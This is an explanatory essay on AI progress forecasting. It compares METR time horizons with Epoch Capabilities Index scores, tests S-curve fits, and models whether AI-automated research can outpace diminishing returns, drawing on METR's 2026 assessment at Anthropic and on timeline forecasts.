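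*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training computing will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Progress would slow similarly if companies spent the same amount on chips every year. The computing they bought would still grow by 49 percent a year if performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate. OpenAI's computing and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so in Whitfill's model the time horizon would then double about every 21 months, a third of its earlier pace.

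## Whether AI capability scores follow an exponential or an S-curve

METR's chart of time horizons rises ever more steeply. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, looks much closer to a straight line. Some researchers have found an S-curve in the same time horizons that METR calls exponential. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how to turn thousands of test results into one number.

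### How the two scores work

METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and works out how long each task takes a human expert. The original set had 170 tasks, from small steps in everyday software work to machine-learning projects that take an expert about eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The time horizon h is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent.

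tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. Those two numbers determine its whole success curve, which gives rates of about 98 percent on one-minute tasks, 66 percent on one-hour tasks and 26 percent on eight-hour tasks. These times describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model worked on it.

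The ECI relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who took different tests. For a mathematics index on the same scale, Epoch AI writes the chance that a model answers a question correctly as σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from which models got which questions right. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

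The two formulas have the same shape, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. A model family that gains the same number of points every year on the ECI should therefore multiply its time horizon by the same factor every year. A straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other can describe the same progress, and neither is the true shape of AI ability. A forecaster can look for a change of pace, which would appear as a bend in the ECI line or a change in the time horizon's doubling time.

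### Why a percentage has to flatten

Epoch AI's formula shows how the 100 percent cap on an ordinary benchmark turns steady gains in ability into an S-curve. The table applies the formula, with a = 1, to an easier test with a difficulty of 2 and a harder one with a difficulty of 6.

| Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
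| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability grows by the same amount from each row to the next. Someone who followed only the easier test would think progress had nearly stopped after the third row, just as scores on the harder test started to climb.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) inferred diminishing returns from a score of the first kind, MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

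By 2025 the best models already answered roughly nine-tenths of MMLU correctly, so another gain of 16 points was impossible. If the first gain started from 44 percent and the last from 90, the first removed 29 percent of the remaining errors and the last removed 36 percent. In terms of Epoch AI's formula, the odds of a right answer grew 1.9-fold in the first gain and 1.6-fold in the last. Progress measured by these odds slowed modestly, while progress measured in raw points appears to collapse. The spending figures cover a whole industry, very little of which was trying to raise MMLU scores.

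El Louadi also plots models' prediction error from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no acceleration, but calculates that line by applying Kaplan's scaling law to the growth in training compute. This method would have produced a smooth line whatever the models' actual errors were.

### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

A time horizon has no maximum, so this objection doesn't apply to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

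h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. METR had tried a curve of this kind and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. If the inflection point fell between those releases, the ceiling would be between three and four hours.

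The early inflection point depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve gives an early model a horizon of 10 seconds and METR measured five minutes. The curve is off by a factor of 30, but because the gap is less than five minutes, it counts for less than a 4 percent miss on GPT-5. The early models therefore have little effect on the fit, which mostly follows the last few. The S-curve has an average squared error in horizons of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR's line minimizes a different kind of error. They also tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

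Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows in proportion to its length. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and 2.3 times after METR added more tasks. Fitting the horizons directly gives the most weight to the longest ones, which are also the least certain. But METR's logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model, so a slowdown in the latest releases would barely move a line fitted to seven years of data.

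The growth rate in 2025 provided a simpler check. A logistic curve's percentage growth falls to half its original rate by the inflection point. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Percentage growth was therefore about half again as fast as over the longer record, whereas under the S-curve it should have halved.

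### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also built a more interesting model, in which ability is a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning term covers what it gains from training to reason step by step, and is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own S-curve over time. The fitted inflection point for base ability was November 21, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. For reasoning it was June 6, 2026, four months away when the paper came out.

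According to the two-part model, gains from larger models and more data were already fading in late 2024, but reasoning kept the total rising. The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then leveled off while the exponential kept climbing.

A theorem in the paper explains how a series of S-curves can pass for an exponential. Suppose ability is the product of k technologies, each following an S-curve of the same steepness, with midpoints spaced α apart. If x is time, then:

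- before the first midpoint, ability grows in proportion to e^(kx);
- between the first and last midpoints, it is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²);
- after the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

With three technologies, ability at first grows at three times the rate of a single one. Each technology adds little growth after its midpoint, so the rate falls to about twice that of a single technology, then about equal to it, then almost zero. Over a short stretch in the middle, a chart of ability could easily look exponential.

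But the growth rate in the theorem only falls, whereas METR's doubling times were getting shorter, which means the growth rate was rising. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, the growth rate can rise, because the 1 in the formula lets reasoning start from almost nothing and add growth as it improves. The theorem therefore supports the general idea better than it explains the record of 2024 and 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the two kinds of ability multiply.

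They conclude that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will come. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. Kurzweil's succession of technologies likewise depends on new breakthroughs, but he expected the next one to arrive on time.

### What models did next

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the simple S-curve's ceiling when the paper appeared. The figure in the table comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

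| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is at least ten times the ceiling of the simple S-curve. The two-part model's forecast was closer but still too low. A horizon that starts at GPT-5's and doubles every seven months reaches roughly 7 hours in July 2026, when the two-part model's forecast began to level off. Because base ability in the model was nearly flat by then and reasoning was just past its midpoint, the total could at most about double from there, to 13 or 14 hours.

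The original exponential was too low as well. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given about 10 hours by November 2026.

The longest time horizons are rough estimates. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the others would take. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of that length at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably. A few more or fewer successes could change its estimated horizon a lot, though it is unlikely to fall back below four hours.

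In November, METR replaced much of this thin evidence with a larger set of tasks, including far longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models on this set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Most of the human completion times in the new set are still estimates.

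*METR time horizons*, a post on the January update, had already put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because, much as Toby Ord argues, the computing used for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing faster than total computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet, though 2027 will be a better test.

### One speedup or a continuing one

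If AI capability had passed the midpoint of an S-curve, gains on the ECI should have shrunk too. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores and checked how well each predicted later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the ECI, the mathematics index and the logarithm of time horizons. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

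The fourth index, based on a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no speedup. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training models for those conditions. The other three indexes rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so Epoch AI's comparison is evidence of a speedup in 2024 but does not directly test the S-curve.

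The blogger nostalgebraist interprets the record as a single speedup at each company. Companies started training reasoning models at different times, so a chart of the best score from any company will bend each time another one catches up and moves ahead. Separate speedups can then look like one continuing acceleration. If this interpretation is right, forecasters should extend the faster line without expecting it to steepen again.

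In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model shares the top of the index with Anthropic's. The record is 24 points above GPT-5's score from 15 months earlier, a rate of about 19 points a year. Epoch AI had previously put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. One high score is not enough to establish a second speedup, but it is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

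### Shorter horizons on real work

All of this evidence comes from tests, and models could keep improving on tasks that suit a test while improving slowly at everything else. The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks this is happening. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

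At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 1, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October, so the gap was widening.

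The 12-minute horizon is short partly because it requires 80 percent success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If both figures describe the same agents, METR's formula gives them a horizon of about two hours at 50 percent success, which is far longer than 12 minutes but only about a twentieth of a work week. Results also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

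Naam responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The conversion certainly adds error, but evidence that doesn't depend on it supports the same conclusion. Hong tried six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

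The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it sounds. Real assignments may be too vague to complete, or require access that the model doesn't have. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On GPT-5's curve, that higher requirement would cut the 80 percent horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, with no change in the model. If more than 20 percent were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent overall.

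A fixed share of impossible tasks would lower the internal horizon without slowing its growth, so it can't explain the widening gap. A change in the assignments might explain it, because people give a tool harder jobs once it has done easier ones well, and the success rate can then stay flat while the tool improves. It is unclear whether this happened at OpenAI, and four months at one company is a short record either way. Naam's figures are good evidence that the forecasts overstate what models can reliably do at work, but much weaker evidence that progress is slowing.

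### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update included some tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models improved here too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and its ratings are too coarse to calculate a doubling time. Models could be improving at judgment as fast as at programming, but from a lower starting point, or they could be improving much more slowly.

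### What a stall would look like

Each measure would show a stall differently, and each can also give a false alarm.

| Measure | Sign of a stall | What could imitate one | What could hide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score | Scores stop well below the maximum | Faulty questions | Models trained on the test questions |
| Time horizon | Doubling takes several times as long | Too few long tasks | Gains limited to tasks a computer can check |
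| ECI | Yearly gains shrink to a fraction of the old rate | Too few hard benchmarks | The same narrow gains |
| Success at real work | No improvement on similar assignments | Staff assign harder work | Staff assign only work that suits the model |

Gaps in the data can also mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, covers only public models and skips some releases. Several months without a new record may mean only that METR has been busy or that a company has held a model back.

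Both uncapped measures also need tasks that the best models still fail. If a model solves every task in the set, its results are consistent with any horizon longer than the longest task. METR can add longer tasks, but paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so it estimates most of the completion times. As models improve, the part of the curve where a plateau would appear depends increasingly on guesses about how long people would take.

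## Whether AI research done by AI can outrun diminishing returns

When research gets harder, an industry has to put in more effort to keep up its pace, and chipmakers hired more people to do it. AI developers may have another option, because their product can do research. Unlike faster airliners, better computers also help engineers design their successors, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, points out that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. But people still had to come up with most of the ideas. If AI could do that too, every improvement in AI would add to the research effort behind the next one.

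In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Diminishing returns work against this, since each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists use a formula to compare the effects of self-improvement and diminishing returns.

### When the loop speeds up

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then

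growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. As in Bloom's formula for chips, β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same.
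2. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S.
3. Replacing R with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β).
4. Growth therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and stays exponential if it is exactly 1.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months.

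| Doubling | Months if λ/β = 1.5 | Months if λ/β = 1 | Months if λ/β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.0 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 3rd | 4.2 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 6 | 12.0 |
| 10th | 1.3 | 6 | 28.5 |
| All ten together | 31 | 60 | 148 |

With a ratio of 1.5, software gets about 1,000 times better in 31 months, and the formula then predicts infinitely many doublings in the next seven months. That is physically impossible, so the formula must stop holding at some point, but it doesn't show where. With a ratio of 0.5, the same 1,000-fold improvement takes about 12 years, and progress keeps slowing but never approaches a ceiling.

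Even a weak feedback loop could start with a burst of rapid progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If research effort rose 100-fold at once and λ were only 0.25, the pace of progress would triple before diminishing returns began to slow it.

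### What a fixed supply of chips changes

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research effort R depends equally on research labor L and experimental computing power C, so that R = L^0.5 × C^0.5. If computing power is fixed, four times as much labor only doubles the effort, which has the same effect as cutting λ in half. The ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example then drops to 0.75. Each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the last instead of 16 percent less time, and ten doublings take 91 months instead of 31.

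The result is worse if labor cannot replace computing at all. If every useful idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra researchers eventually have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor could replace computing fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Ten years of data on four companies are not enough to tell which version is right.

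Toby Ord points to another limit, the time each cycle takes. A better training method does not help the automated researchers until someone has trained a new model with it, which can take months. In the example with a ratio of 1.5, a 32-fold improvement takes 22 months if the researchers benefit from each discovery immediately. It takes about 25 months if they get a new model every three months, and 34 months if they get one a year. With the delay, the formula no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but each new model still improves on its predecessor by more than the last one did.

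Forethought thinks developers could get around both obstacles, because better algorithms have so far reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Developers could use the freed compute to run more experiments or to finish training sooner.

### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives an estimate of the ratio. If software improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. This means that

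λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

with both rates continuously compounded. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. That is a compromise between about eight months for training models and about four for running them. If research effort grew less than fourfold a year, the ratio was above 1. Forethought uses the number of human researchers to represent effort and concludes that software probably did grow faster.

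That choice matters a great deal, because computing for experiments was also growing. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every year and computing for experiments quadrupled. The table shows how strong the loop would be once AI did all the research with a fixed number of chips. A value above 1 means progress accelerates.

| What past software progress depended on | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
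| Researchers only | 2.0 |
| Researchers and computing equally | 0.67 |
| The same, with better software also making experiments cheaper | 0.8 |

In the first row, the strength is ln 4 / ln 2. In the second, total effort grew about 2.8-fold a year, which gives a ratio of 1.33, but half of that effort came from computing that has now stopped growing. In the third, experiments need less computing, which helps, but not enough, because this must have helped in the past as well. The same history is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much past progress was due to computing.

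Other considerations raise the estimate. Efficiency figures mostly leave out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more than doing old tasks with less computing. In particular domains, some techniques used later in training had the same effect as training with five times as much computing.

Forethought also looked at a study of algorithms outside AI. On very large datasets, nearly half of the algorithm families had seen basically no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models have so far been among the fast improvers, but software progress can stall too.

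### The argument from computational complexity

Complexity theory, the study of how much more computation problems take as they get larger, suggests another reason for diminishing returns. In an early 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, the computer scientist Ed Felten illustrated this with chess. Elo points measure players' strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially.

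Felten suggested that designing better machines might be similar. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He thought this very plausible but said nobody could know for sure.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a unit of output. A lead of 100 Elo points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. The straight line in ratings therefore means exponential growth in odds, much as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index can match exponential growth in time horizons. If research output grows like odds rather than ratings, chess gives no reason to expect only logarithmic returns, and the outcome again depends on λ and β.

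Ramez Naam made a related argument years before he criticized forecasts based on time horizons, and Gwern Branwen quotes it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam thought that creating a mind of intelligence 2 was probably more than twice as hard as creating one of intelligence 1. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, the second mind can do twice as much work and create a third of intelligence 2 × √2, or 2.83. The next two reach 3.36 and 3.67, with each gain smaller than the last, and the series approaches 4.

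Naam also wrote that under this rule an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This does not follow, because the team had built an AI smarter than itself. By the same rule, the successor should be 41 percent smarter than the AI that designed it.

The ceiling at 4 comes from assuming that each generation starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. If each generation can build on all the earlier work, intelligence rises by almost the same amount every generation and has no ceiling. In the feedback model, this corresponds to a ratio of 0.5. Naam's assumption about difficulty therefore supports a slowdown but not a ceiling.

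Gwern's main reply is that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while useful work seldom involves the worst case or needs an exact answer. The best-known example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities, and for a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world they found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. People can also change a problem to make it easier, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

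Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, which can differ by orders of magnitude between a well-designed system and a poorly designed one. Naam's calculation leaves out the possibility that an AI will get more computers. Gwern adds that a small advantage on each task can have large consequences if it compounds.

These replies are convincing against the claim that complexity theory rules out AI far more capable than people, but they do less to show that progress will accelerate. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a system with 1,000 times as much computing power can be about 32 times as intelligent, but the next doubling of intelligence is still four times as hard as the last.

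### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

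The public part of the estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. The gap may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

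METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which, according to METR, were meant to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part that matters most for predicting a stall.

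The finding also suggests how steep the diminishing returns are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from growth in training computing. If software had supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

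Better software in turn requires more than labor. If experiments matter as much as labor, research labor has to increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra roughly estimates 10 times, because several months at the faster pace have also used up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report 12. If these figures are right, making progress twice as fast took about ten times as much effective labor.

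Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. He based this on an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged per day by the second quarter of 2026. His result is a minimum for an earlier period, so it is compatible with Cotra's estimate but does not confirm it.

### Is the loop strong enough?

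In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He drew partly on OpenAI's data about its own research. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

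Naam and METR address different questions. METR compared the pace of progress in two periods, and Anthropic kept adding people and chips during both. Naam asks what would happen if AI had to keep up the acceleration without more people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguishes it from the full automation of AI research, which people often confuse with it.

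The feedback model can be used to roughly compare the two estimates. Suppose people and chips keep growing at their usual rates, and AI adds a feedback loop of strength x, where a strength of 1 is enough for the loop to sustain itself. Once the pace has settled, progress is 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be without the loop. In Naam's estimate, x is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would speed up progress by 11 to 25 percent. The table converts METR's figures in the same way, counting AI's 80 percent share on a logarithmic scale.

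| Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Loop strength, x | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.31 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.74 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.41 | 0.58 | 1.7 |

Naam's estimate is thus close to what METR's lower figures imply, but METR's main estimate implies a loop at least twice as strong. The difference could be real, since the two used data from different companies, or it could come from the choice of models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change of pace. The faster trend is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

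A serious weakness of the table is its assumption that the pace has settled, which means any finite speed-up implies a loop weaker than 1. If progress at Anthropic was still accelerating in October 2026, the loop may be stronger than the table suggests, possibly strong enough to sustain itself. If newly useful tools had only given the company a temporary burst, the loop may be weaker. One year of scores is not enough to tell these cases apart, especially when the benchmarks behind them are increasingly saturated.

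### How far forecasts differ

METR's assessment immediately changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

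Lifland and colleagues reached this view with several methods, whose central dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. For example, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. Most of the methods use data from the same company and several depend on METR's estimate, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They also could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

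Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, which may not hold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who has been much more cautious, argued in 2025 that full automation of work was still decades away. He doubts that software research alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

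Neither side predicts a plateau. Erdil allows for many years of slower growth but still expects AI to end up doing nearly all human work. The two sides differ mainly over whether AI-driven gains in research will compound, and another year of data from Anthropic should help answer that. If λ/β is well above 1 and chips do not hold research back, progress at Anthropic should be much more than twice the old pace by late 2027. If the pace stayed near double, that would suggest AI was only just keeping up with the growing difficulty of the research. If it fell back toward the old rate while spending on chips and staff kept growing, diminishing returns would be the most likely explanation.
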